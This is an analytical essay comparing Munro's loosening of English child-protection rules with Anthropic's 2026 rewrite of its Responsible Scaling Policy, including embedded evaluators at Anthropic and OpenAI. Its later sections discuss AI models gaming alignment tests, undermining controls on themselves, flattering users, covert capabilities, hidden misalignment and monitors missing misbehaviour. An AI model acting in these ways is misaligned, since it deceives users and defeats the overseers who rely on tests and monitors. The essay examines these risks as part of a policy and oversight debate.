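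A fall in these numbers is not always good news. Munro had warned that a council may remove few children either because it helps families skilfully or because it fails to notice which children are in danger.

### Family Safeguarding in Hertfordshire

Hertfordshire's Family Safeguarding produced the most striking figures of the Innovation Programme. When parents have problems with drugs, alcohol, mental illness or domestic violence, conventional teams refer them to other services, which often have waiting lists. In January 2015 Hertfordshire began putting specialists in these problems into the same teams as its children's social workers. It also trained staff in motivational interviewing, a way of helping people find their own reasons to change.

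Researchers from the University of Bedfordshire found that the number of child protection plans in Hertfordshire fell by 30% between March 2015 and June 2016, and that fewer children entered care, Community Care reported. The council later said that plans had fallen by 49% since January 2015, from 1,032 to 530, according to Community Care's *Council halves child protection plans after radical service change*. The number of plans in England stayed at about 50,000 over roughly the same period, so Hertfordshire was not just following a national trend.

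But the evaluation mainly compared Hertfordshire with its own past. The council had about £4.8 million of government money for the project, and it decided itself which children needed a plan. Ofsted's inspectors praised the work but warned that the approach risked "naive" practice, as CYP Now's *Ofsted praises work to keep children at home* reported. A social worker trying hard to work with parents and keep a family together may believe the parents too readily. The inspectors said senior leaders had recognised this danger and were strengthening their checks.

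Other councils then adopted the model, and a second evaluation called it "replicable and effective", Community Care reported. A trial in five councils, including Lancashire and Wandsworth, should provide stronger evidence. Evaluators have randomly staggered the starting dates to compare councils already using the model with those still waiting for it. They will measure whether children enter care within 18 months of a referral, according to Foundations' *Family Safeguarding Model*. The pandemic disrupted the rollout, which began in autumn 2020, and the results are due in March 2028. A non-randomised study of more councils is due a year earlier, according to Foundations' *Evaluating the impact of Family Safeguarding on Children's Social Care outcomes*.

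Such trials are hard to complete. Foundations, which tests services for children and families on the government's behalf, also planned a randomised trial of Family Valued, an approach from Leeds that brings relatives together to make their own plan for a child. It cancelled the trial after disruptions to the random allocation and the timetable, and instead compared trends between councils.

Even a good result for Family Safeguarding would be weak evidence about the effect of discretion, because Hertfordshire gave its social workers new colleagues, new training and a new way of discussing cases. Any of these could have helped under the old rules.

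### Signs of Safety and the rest of the Innovation Programme

Signs of Safety, which began in Western Australia in the 1990s, spread further than either model. A social worker and a family write down together what people are worried about, what is going well and what needs to happen. Everyone then scores the child's safety from 0 to 10 and can discuss the differences, so a mother who says eight can ask why the social worker said three. After her review, Munro worked with Andrew Turnell, one of the method's creators, to introduce it in ten English councils with money from the Innovation Programme.

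Many social workers liked the method, and it gave families a clearer idea of what the council wanted from them. But in 2018 Lucy Sheehan and colleagues reviewed the existing research and found little or no evidence that it kept children out of care. In a 2020 evaluation, Mary Baginsky and colleagues did not find better outcomes for children either. Councils had used the method very unevenly, so either poor delivery or a weakness in the method might explain the result.

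The programme's overall figures were more favourable. According to the *Children's Social Care Innovation Programme Final evaluation report*, service quality rose in 42 of the 45 first-round projects that reported outcomes. But these findings came after only 10 to 18 months and relied heavily on interviews with staff, families and others. People often say a new service is better when they have just put a lot of effort into it or received more attention from it. A later review of 50 projects found significant measurable benefits in only a minority, including Family Safeguarding.

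### What pulled the other way

The guidance began to grow again almost as soon as the government cut it. The 97-page edition of 2013 linked to 45 further documents with about 3,500 pages in total, while the edition it replaced linked to ten documents with 424 pages. The two counts may not be strictly comparable, and social workers can ignore documents that aren't relevant to their question, but much of the advice had moved elsewhere rather than disappeared. By 2018 the guidance linked to nearly 90 documents, and the 2026 edition is itself almost twice as long as the 2013 edition.

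Councils also kept paperwork that no rule required, because they feared what inspectors would think. The project in the five councils had aimed to cut administration enough to free 20% of social workers' time. One council did not take part because it was already under orders to improve after an inspection. In the other four, consultants designed a set of shorter forms, but the councils were reluctant to try them and the work produced only a single weekly record.

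Bostock and colleagues found that some of these councils wanted Ofsted to promise not to mark them down for recording less. Ofsted could not promise this, so the councils carried on as before. Some were also busy installing new case software. One senior manager described staff who wanted an exact answer before they would try anything new, and said, "I wonder what we've done to them that they can't take a risk".

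The people who had championed the changes often left, and when the 2017 evaluation came out, only one of the leaders who had signed the five councils up was still in place. Some of the councils' units had grown much larger than Hackney's, and only the specialist units for teenagers shared cases. Social workers who had read about the original model found that their council had kept its name but dropped the parts that cost money.

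Councils also had much less money. Government funding for English councils fell by 49% in real terms between 2010–11 and 2017–18, according to the National Audit Office. Council tax made up some of the difference, so the money councils could spend fell by about 29%. Munro had asked for investment in training at the start and argued that skilled help would save money later, because more children could safely stay at home. Many councils had to cut spending first. They spared child protection teams more than most services, partly by cutting early help.

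The cuts make it difficult to judge Munro's ideas. A social worker in 2016 had fewer deadlines than one in 2009, but also fewer places to send a struggling parent. If her decisions were no better, it could be because discretion does not help, or because she had too little to offer the family whatever she decided.

### Reforms since 2022

By September 2022 the shortage of staff was severe, with one in five posts for children's social workers in England vacant. In May of that year, Josh MacAlister, the founder of a training scheme for social workers, had published the independent review of children's social care that ministers had commissioned. He found that the system spent too much on crises and too little on helping families earlier, and asked for about £2.6 billion over four years to change it. In its 2023 response, the government offered £200 million over two years.

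MacAlister's answer to poor decisions was closer to Munro's than to Laming's. He wanted experienced specialists to take part in the most serious cases, so that a newly qualified social worker would not have to decide alone whether a child was in danger. He also proposed structured training and support for social workers' first five years in the job.

The government tried out many of these ideas in ten areas, beginning with Dorset, Lincolnshire and Wolverhampton. Each set up a team of child protection specialists from the council, the police and the health service. The Department for Education's *Families first for children pathfinder implementation and process evaluation report* examines whether the areas could put the changes into practice during the first phase, but it cannot show whether children were safer.

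Ministers began extending the approach to the whole country in April 2025 without waiting for an answer. They provided more than £500 million for the first year, and the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act then made the specialist teams compulsory. They had also loosened an important rule in 2023. Previously, a social worker had to lead the work with a child in need, but councils can now let a family support worker or another professional do so under a qualified social worker's supervision. Councils therefore have more choice about who helps a family, but less about how they organise their response to serious harm.

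### What better judgment depended on

Social workers appeared to do their best work where they had time for each family, a supervisor who knew the case, and colleagues who could question their first impressions. Forrester and colleagues found some excellent work in conventional teams too, and it usually depended on an outstanding manager. They also listed good administrators, managers who put children's welfare first, enough space, and working printers among the things that helped.

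*What have we learned about good social work systems and practice* (2024), a summary of wider research, reports good evidence for supervision, group discussion of cases, access to clinical expertise, and teams that include specialists in adults' problems. The *Children's social care innovation programme final evaluation report*, another such summary, lists much the same features. The two share some sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

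Training is easier to provide than any of these, but according to the 2024 summary it is unlikely to change practice by itself. Forrester led a randomised trial of training in motivational interviewing in one London council and reported it with colleagues in 2018. The trained social workers became slightly more skilled, but the families they worked with did no better than other families.

Researchers observed and scored social workers' practice, so the evidence that these conditions improve it is reasonably good, although the studies could rarely rule out that the better teams had hired better people. Evidence that the conditions make children safer is weak, because most of the studies counted plans and admissions to care, and a council can reduce both by helping families or by overlooking danger.

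There is hardly any evidence that social workers recover their judgment once the rules are gone. The evidence covers eight councils over about a year, with 22 case files and 40 interviews, and most of those councils wrote new deadlines as soon as they could. Social workers valued the extra freedom, and some used it to get to know families better, while others let cases drift. A practitioner surveyed for the Munro Review had predicted that without timescales some people would do better work, some would never make a decision, and some would carry on exactly as before.

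## How Anthropic loosened its own safety rules

English ministers cut the rules for social workers after Munro, an outside reviewer, told them to. Anthropic wrote its own Responsible Scaling Policy and rewrote it in February 2026, removing its best-known rule, the promise to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gave reasons that often resemble Munro's. He also described how safety rules affect the people who work under them, which few people at AI companies have done.

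### How the old policy worked

The 2023 policy tied each threshold of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards, which Anthropic called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-3 was mainly for models that could help people with fairly modest resources and skills make chemical or biological weapons, and it required filters against misuse and better security against theft. When Anthropic (2026) announced the new version, it said it had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill in the details as those capabilities came closer.

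Under its old policy, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the models got ahead of the safeguards. Staff generally understood the policy to mean that if a new model could dramatically speed up AI research, the company would have to either stop or protect that model from hackers working for a foreign state.

Williams and Freund point out that the promise always had an exception. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards whenever a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger, including from its own models, and press the American government to regulate.

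### A testing deadline and a narrower standard

Anthropic had loosened smaller rules before. The original policy required a full round of tests at least every three months, and in October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had forced teams to test often when they could have been testing more thoroughly and improving their methods.

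Anthropic also listed its own lapses on the page that records changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests finished three days late because staff wanted more time to draw out what the model could do. Some tests left out basic techniques for doing this, such as letting the model reason step by step before it answers. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses put safety at much risk.

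This closely resembles what happened with the seven-day limit on initial assessments. Staff missed the deadline because they were doing better work, and a team that met it with a hasty test would have looked more compliant. The missing techniques matter more than the three-day delay, because a model can look harmless when testers have not tried hard enough. Anthropic did not say whether the deadline also caused staff to leave out those techniques.

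A change in May 2025 is harder to judge. That month, Anthropic first activated ASL-3 and narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who steals a model. The company argued that at this level the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round the filters, and that few employees were capable of such a theft. That may be right, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just as it began to apply. According to Karnofsky, staff had disagreed about what the standard was for, and some had believed that it covered employees with authorised access.

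### What the rules achieved

Karnofsky had helped METR, the independent evaluator, develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 and began pushing for a rewrite the following month. His account is more credible because he was criticising a design that was partly his own, though he was also defending his employer's decision.

He credits the old policy with a partial success. He believes that Anthropic would not have become as good at blocking jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions) for biological and chemical weapons without a very similar policy. Researchers prioritized classifiers, programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content, largely because the policy pressured them to.

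Once the classifiers existed, engineers had to run them in the live product without making it slow or expensive. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions the classifiers had blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure companies selling access to the models ran the same checks. Many of these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. Because leadership had publicly declared the goal, the official in charge of the policy could get involved in all these decisions.

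The written record helped too. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it published a report explaining why it thought the safeguards were good enough. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, found that collecting the information in one place exposed the weakest parts of the argument. Afterwards, whenever somebody suggested relaxing a filter, colleagues pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next report.

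Karnofsky is not sure that blocking these particular jailbreaks was worth the effort, but he thinks the work proved that a company's policy can make it do things it would otherwise have neglected.

### The side effects

Karnofsky warned that a rule can backfire if it demands a lot of work for a small gain in safety. People may try to follow its wording and lose sight of its purpose. The staff who care most about safety often do this work, so compliance can take them away from more important problems. He described both problems mainly as dangers of rigid rules and gave few examples from Anthropic.

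His closest example concerns security. To meet ASL-3, Anthropic focused much of its effort on a few measures, especially limits on how much data could leave its systems, which make a model slow to steal because it is a very large file. Karnofsky thought this was a reasonable bet, but he worried that the company had neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected against a wider range of attacks. If he is right, the standard concentrated attention on the things it specified, as performance indicators did in social work.

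Karnofsky was more definite about the pressure on risk assessments. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that within two years their models would cross thresholds requiring protection against state-backed hackers. He saw no way to provide that protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much. Anyone who declared that a model had crossed such a threshold would therefore do the company great damage. He felt strong pressure to conclude that models had not crossed the thresholds, although he did not think anyone had made an unreasonable decision.

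Fear of blame encouraged social workers in English councils to find danger. Anthropic had the opposite incentive, because finding danger would have hurt the company.

A decision from 10 February 2026, two weeks before Anthropic rewrote its rules, shows how this might have worked. The company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that ruling this out relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, so any pressure probably affected how it classified the model more than the safety work it did.

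Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the thresholds failed as a warning. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, yet the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

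The company's other main reason was competition. It argued that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

### What replaced the pause

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release, unless a rival has gone ahead without equivalent safeguards | A duty to delay only in certain competitive situations |
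| Safeguards for much more capable models | Anthropic's own obligation, though largely undefined | Recommendations for the whole industry |
| Plans for safety work | Whatever the next level would require | A public roadmap of dated, non-binding goals |
| Regular reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A risk report every three to six months |
| Outside review of reports | Some expert advice | Compulsory in narrow circumstances |

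The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks every developer should do. The gap is widest for models that could greatly speed up research. Anthropic recommends that a developer with such a model make a strong argument that even a state-backed team could not steal or misuse it, and that the rules also bind the developer's own chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep complete records of its important development work, use AI tools to search those records for suspicious behaviour, and regularly check its models' conduct. It says of the stricter recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

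Anthropic may still have to wait in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is under control. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match them, delaying if necessary. The policy contains no comparable promise for a close race against a rival with weaker safeguards, which is probably the most likely case.

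The roadmap is meant to push staff to get things done, as the old policy did. Karnofsky compares it to running five kilometres, where he runs faster when he aims for a personal best than when he aims for a world record. He expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews to motivate staff nearly as well as the threat of a pause.

One early goal gives him some support. Anthropic promised that by January 2027 its method of finding jailbreaks would match or beat the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it completed this goal in October, after comparing its automated system with the outsiders' results from April to September. The company judged its own success, but it had at least set itself a result to achieve. A target number of tests would have been easier to tick off, like sending 200 social workers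 on a course. Another early goal was only to launch some security research projects, which Anthropic did by April before setting more detailed goals for them.

In its risk reports, the company must explain why it thinks a model's benefits justify its risks, and admit any roadmap goals it has missed. The reports cover publicly released models and some that only staff can use. The chief executive and the official in charge of the policy approve each report. If these two rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must also approve the report.

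Anthropic must arrange an outside review, public or private, if the trust asks for one. Otherwise it must do so only if a report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the conclusions. Anthropic has said it will seek such reviews more often than it has to.

### Four revisions and a threshold

Anthropic revised the new policy four times between April and July 2026. Some changes tightened it by giving the trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers, and by requiring the company to disclose when it has cut something from a public report. Others loosened it. The policy at first required Anthropic to show the complete risk reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, but since July the minimum has been 200 employees. Anthropic attributed this change to the sensitivity of some material and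 the company's growth.

Anthropic rewrote the research threshold twice. In February the test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers could not tell whether this meant progress in AI capabilities or in researchers' output, so in April the company specified capabilities. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if AI's help was merely making up for a slowdown elsewhere. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Changing a definition that people have misunderstood is reasonable, but a company that keeps changing a threshold while its models approach it will attract suspicion.

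On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company said it had based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though the company was uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic had met the threshold by July.

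Karnofsky had predicted that the company would find it easier to be honest about risk once admitting it no longer triggered a pause. The November declaration fits that prediction, since a similar finding could have stopped the company's work under the old policy. But Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, which gave it strong legal reasons to disclose anything that might affect its business. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The declaration may not even trigger an outside review unless the trust asks for one, because the automatic duty applies to a model that has crossed the threshold, and the filing was about future models.

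### Broken promises

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic was right to announce the change before breaking the old rules, but he complained that people had relied on those rules when deciding whether to work for the company or support it. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Odysseus tied to the mast.

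Habryka also thought that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic should have abandoned it, but he still wanted the company to be held accountable for having made a bad promise.

Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, but he accepted that the company was responsible for giving the impression of a firmer commitment. He thought treating every loosening as dishonourable would make people afraid to admit mistakes. Hubinger maintained that he had said where the lines were but never that they could not move. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, said the company had misjudged how governments and rivals would behave.

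The old policy's exit clause answers only part of the complaint. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival reached a threshold first, whereas the new policy often lets Anthropic be the first to reach one. A promise that Anthropic can revise still has some value, since Karnofsky needed a year to get this one changed. But anyone who took the old promise as fixed now has good reason to give the new ones less weight.

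Mowshowitz promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period in a way that really hurt the company. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, but the pause was voluntary.

### Who decides whether an argument is strong

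In a second post, Mowshowitz discussed the new text, which centrally requires a "strong argument" that a model is safe enough. He asked who would decide whether an argument was strong. Anthropic would presumably decide for its own models, and a company that badly wants to release a model can nearly always convince itself that its argument is strong. He also objected that nothing in the policy is a gate that a model must pass before release.

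Karnofsky thinks it is partly an advantage that the reports' conclusions do not automatically stop a product, because people can write more frankly. Mowshowitz agreed that this would probably make the reports more honest. When Fish and colleagues designed their reviews of child protection cases, they similarly asked agencies to hold back from discipline so that staff would talk. But in England, the reviewers were not reviewing their own decisions.

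Williams and Freund, of the research institute GovAI, were hostile to the new policy at first but came to support it on balance. They thought it better for a company to admit what it will not do than to leave in place a promise it would break, and they valued the information about unreleased models. But they noted that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports. They suggested that it could have promised a minimum number of staff for its roadmap goals, or required the board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability.

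Karnofsky replied that hardly anyone had experience of outside review. A reviewer would see very sensitive information, and the company could not easily answer an unfair verdict without revealing more. Many possible reviewers also had friends at Anthropic, or might one day depend on donations from its staff. These difficulties are real, but they are reasons to help create better reviewers, as Williams and Freund proposed. METR has since reviewed parts of the August risk report.

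### Rivals and lawmakers

Williams and Freund also feared other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return. Karnofsky expected little harm, because he doubted any leading company would have paused for long under such a policy. He hoped companies would instead compete to publish better risk reports.

It is too early to tell who is right. Some rivals, including OpenAI, had loosened their frameworks well before February 2026. But OpenAI still paused some of its work on Astra in August, so Anthropic's example had evidently not made every rival unwilling to stop.

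If no company can safely pause alone, governments have to act, and Williams and Freund thought Anthropic's lobbying had fallen short of what its own argument required. The company has since done more, though critics have objected to some of it. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates complained in October that a leaked bill Anthropic had drafted would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company agreed to revise it. The same month, Anthropic added to its roadmap a plan for policies on the speed of AI research, due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

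In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law that would require audits and limit how fast AI may improve itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

### Munro's reasons and Anthropic's

Munro and Karnofsky both argued that detailed rules written in advance had distracted skilled people from the purpose of their work, but their evidence was very different. Munro was an outsider who heard from people at every level and from many employers, and independent researchers had already watched social workers cut corners to meet deadlines. Karnofsky reported what he had seen at one company, which has not published interviews with its staff or figures for how they spent their time. England also tested looser deadlines in eight councils before changing them nationwide.

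Munro's case had no equivalent of the argument from competition, since Haringey did not lose families to a neighbouring council if it assessed them more carefully. A company that drops an expensive rule because its rivals don't have it also saves money, so outsiders should examine its reasons more closely. They may still find those reasons sound, as Williams and Freund largely did.

Anthropic's longer testing interval closely resembles Munro's reforms, because it gave staff more time to do the same job properly. The pause rule that Anthropic removed was different, because it limited how much danger the company would create. Munro wanted fewer deadlines and shorter forms, but she never suggested that a council could leave a child in danger because other councils did.

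Anthropic would answer that a council can protect a child by acting alone, whereas pausing alone may protect nobody if a developer's rivals carry on. The case for dropping the pause depends on whether that is true, and the evidence from England cannot settle it.

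## Whether AI companies can be trusted with the same discretion

Munro did not lay it out this way, but her case for giving social workers more discretion works as an argument with four premises:

1. People who have to follow detailed rules stop using their judgment.
2. The people who would use that judgment are competent.
3. They want the outcome that is safest for the people affected.
4. Someone independent can see their mistakes and correct them.

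Munro focused on the effect of the rules and could largely assume that social workers wanted children to be safe. An AI company that asks for the same discretion needs all four premises to be true of it.

### How much judgment the rules displace

The evidence that rules got in the way of social work was good. The evidence that removing them improved anyone's judgment was much thinner.

Anthropic's old three-month testing deadline also got in the way of good work, and Karnofsky described similar problems. But AI companies have far fewer rules than English social workers had in 2011, and they wrote their safety frameworks themselves and can rewrite them, so they have no lost discretion to regain. They are closer to British social work in 1974, when the government had only just begun to issue guidance on child abuse.

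### Competence without a profession

Only people registered with the regulator, Social Work England, may call themselves social workers in England, and the regulator can strike them off. Registration guarantees only a minimum of training, but it also gives a social worker standards that do not come from her employer. If a manager tells her to record a visit she did not make, she can answer that doing so would risk her registration. Engineers at AI companies have no such registration to lose. Whistleblower laws protect some of them if they report a danger, but no professional body tells them when they have a duty to refuse.

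A licensing exam would be hard to write, because so little of the knowledge is settled. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) calls the science of how people might lose control of AI "nascent", and says even that is generous. Researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may only mean that the model learned to game the test during training.

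Social workers also work with uncertain signs, but an experienced team leader has known hundreds of families and has seen the outcomes of many of their cases. Staff at a frontier developer may be very good at building models but have no comparable record of judging which ones are dangerous.

### Commercial motives

A social worker gains nothing by leaving a child in danger, but her council might save money, because places in care are expensive. Public bodies therefore have conflicts of interest too, but these conflicts are much larger at a company whose staff often own shares in it and whose rivals may release a better model next month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that outside evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Many of the people at AI companies whose decisions they evaluate could not meet that standard.

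In October Nathan Calvin of Encode listed nine reasons to doubt Anthropic's intentions, and Mowshowitz (2026) published Dario Amodei's reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin's reasons included Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power, its heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and its abandoned promise to pause. He also cited a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed its models' break-ins on a misconfiguration. Anthropic later retracted part of the letter.

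Amodei answered by listing decisions that had cost the company money, such as supporting SB 53 and running strict filters against biological misuse. He called the computing deals ordinary business, admitted that Anthropic could have handled some matters better, and defended the looser policy as necessary flexibility. He argued more broadly that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry, and can do so much more effectively if its own models are among the best.

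He may be right, and the costly decisions are evidence of good intentions. But his theory provides a safety reason for almost anything that keeps Anthropic ahead, including the computing deals, so an outsider can't use those decisions to tell whether safety or profit came first. A social worker's motives are easier to read because she has no business to protect.

### A few people deciding for everyone

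When a council wants a care order, a judge has to agree, the parents can have a lawyer, and a guardian speaks for the child. When a developer decides that a model is safe enough, no judge reviews the decision and nobody represents the people it will affect. England also has many councils, so people can compare one that makes poor decisions with the others. There are only a few frontier developers, and they use similar methods, so they could all be making the same mistake.

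Munro's principle of judging a decision by how well the professional made it is fair to a social worker, who will face another difficult case next week and can handle it differently. It is less useful where one bad outcome could harm everyone irreversibly. A child's death is irreversible too, but the service survives and can protect other children. A developer can't take back a stolen model, and if humans lost control of AI altogether, there might be no opportunity to review the decision.

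AI developers can reverse many of their decisions. OpenAI, for example, withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users within days of releasing it. Discretion is reasonable where a company can notice a mistake and undo it, so the objection to discretion is strongest for the few decisions a company could not reverse.

### The case for firm rules

Kroll and colleagues give the best reason to distrust a company's judgment even when its staff are honest. Organisations tend to underestimate risk, and they have stronger incentives to improve their products than to find out what could go wrong. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA had repeatedly seen damage to the rubber seals on its rockets. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. Kroll and colleagues conclude that safety depends partly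 on people following procedures even when these seem unnecessary.

A developer that has released ten models without a disaster could learn the same false lesson. A firm rule also reflects a judgment, but people made that judgment before the release date was close and the money was spent. The rule gives cautious staff something to point to in a meeting, as Karnofsky found when Anthropic was building its filters.

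A firm rule also helps outsiders, who can see whether a company has stopped even if they cannot assess its competence or motives. Williams and Freund note that under the old promise, Anthropic would have attracted public scrutiny, and possibly regulators, if it had released a dangerous model without safeguards, and that a pause would have been a believable warning to governments. They do not expect the same reaction to a risk report in which the company says the risk is too high and then explains why it is going ahead. Mowshowitz similarly objects that the new policy has no gate.

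The best reply is that a badly chosen rule can corrupt the assessment it depends on. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic had kept its promise and relied on the exception for reckless rivals, it would have had a reason to claim that its own model added little risk, even if it added a lot. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) also argue, in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, that fixed standards go out of date. Most people assumed that models that only produced text could not carry out multi-step projects until a program called AutoGPT had them doing so in early 2023, so a safety rule written in 2022 would have tested for the wrong thing.

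But this reply counts mainly against rules that a company triggers by reporting bad news about itself. Nobody has much to gain by misjudging whether a test environment is sealed, or whether the company told the owner of a hacked website within three days. For the expensive rules, such as a pause, the company could let somebody else decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, just as a court, not the council, decides whether the legal test for a care order has been met.

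### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Ofsted has legal powers to inspect councils, which can't choose a friendlier inspector. The nearest equivalent at an AI company is at Anthropic, which announced on 15 October 2026 that it had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access". The six METR staff have company equipment and desks, and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic explained that it wants to be accountable to the public but can't publish everything, because some of the evidence would help criminals or competitors.

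METR publishes its own conclusions, which Anthropic cannot veto, but Anthropic can require redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

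Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they still have to trust METR's interpretation of it. Cotra, who works with METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued in September that readers should not have to rely on that trust. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can check whether the conclusions follow, and a company gains less by hiring an evaluator who is too friendly. Companies can also copy each other's safety methods. The redactions show how hard it is to be this open, since the details that would let an outsider check a conclusion about AI research may also be useful to a rival.

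Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a building that some of those employees also use. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

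Gyges wrote this a month before the access began, and METR has since published criticism of Anthropic, but the point about authority still holds. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. A bank cannot send those supervisors home, and their regulator can order the bank to change. METR can publicly report a mistake by Anthropic, but it can't make the company correct it.

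### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to match Anthropic's offer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, set out narrower agreements covering METR and three other organisations that study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
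| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), including cases its monitors missed | METR sets its priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model as it trains | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

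Assessors working inside the company have the advantage of seeing models before they are finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model just before its release could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Some dangers also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where staff use a model, and testing the model alone would not reveal gaps in those procedures.

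OpenAI can ask assessors to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, and to delay publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's account of its terms, under which OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

The restriction on interviews is more serious. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. The Learning Together method relies mainly on such conversations to find out why a decision made sense at the time. If an engineer says that everyone felt they had to finish by Friday, the logs probably won't show it, and a company's lawyers would be slow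 to confirm it.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agreed, though he was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible assessors. He thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work for OpenAI. That work may well make the models safer, but a consultant who helps a company fix a problem is poorly placed to tell the public how bad it was.

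### What METR made of Anthropic's risk report

METR had also been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports from the outside. In May, it found that one section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and said it expected Anthropic to change the public version (METR, 2026). A reviewer with no formal power can therefore sometimes get a company to correct its reasoning.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. It supports this with eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities" (roughly, the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing), that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company's monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm.

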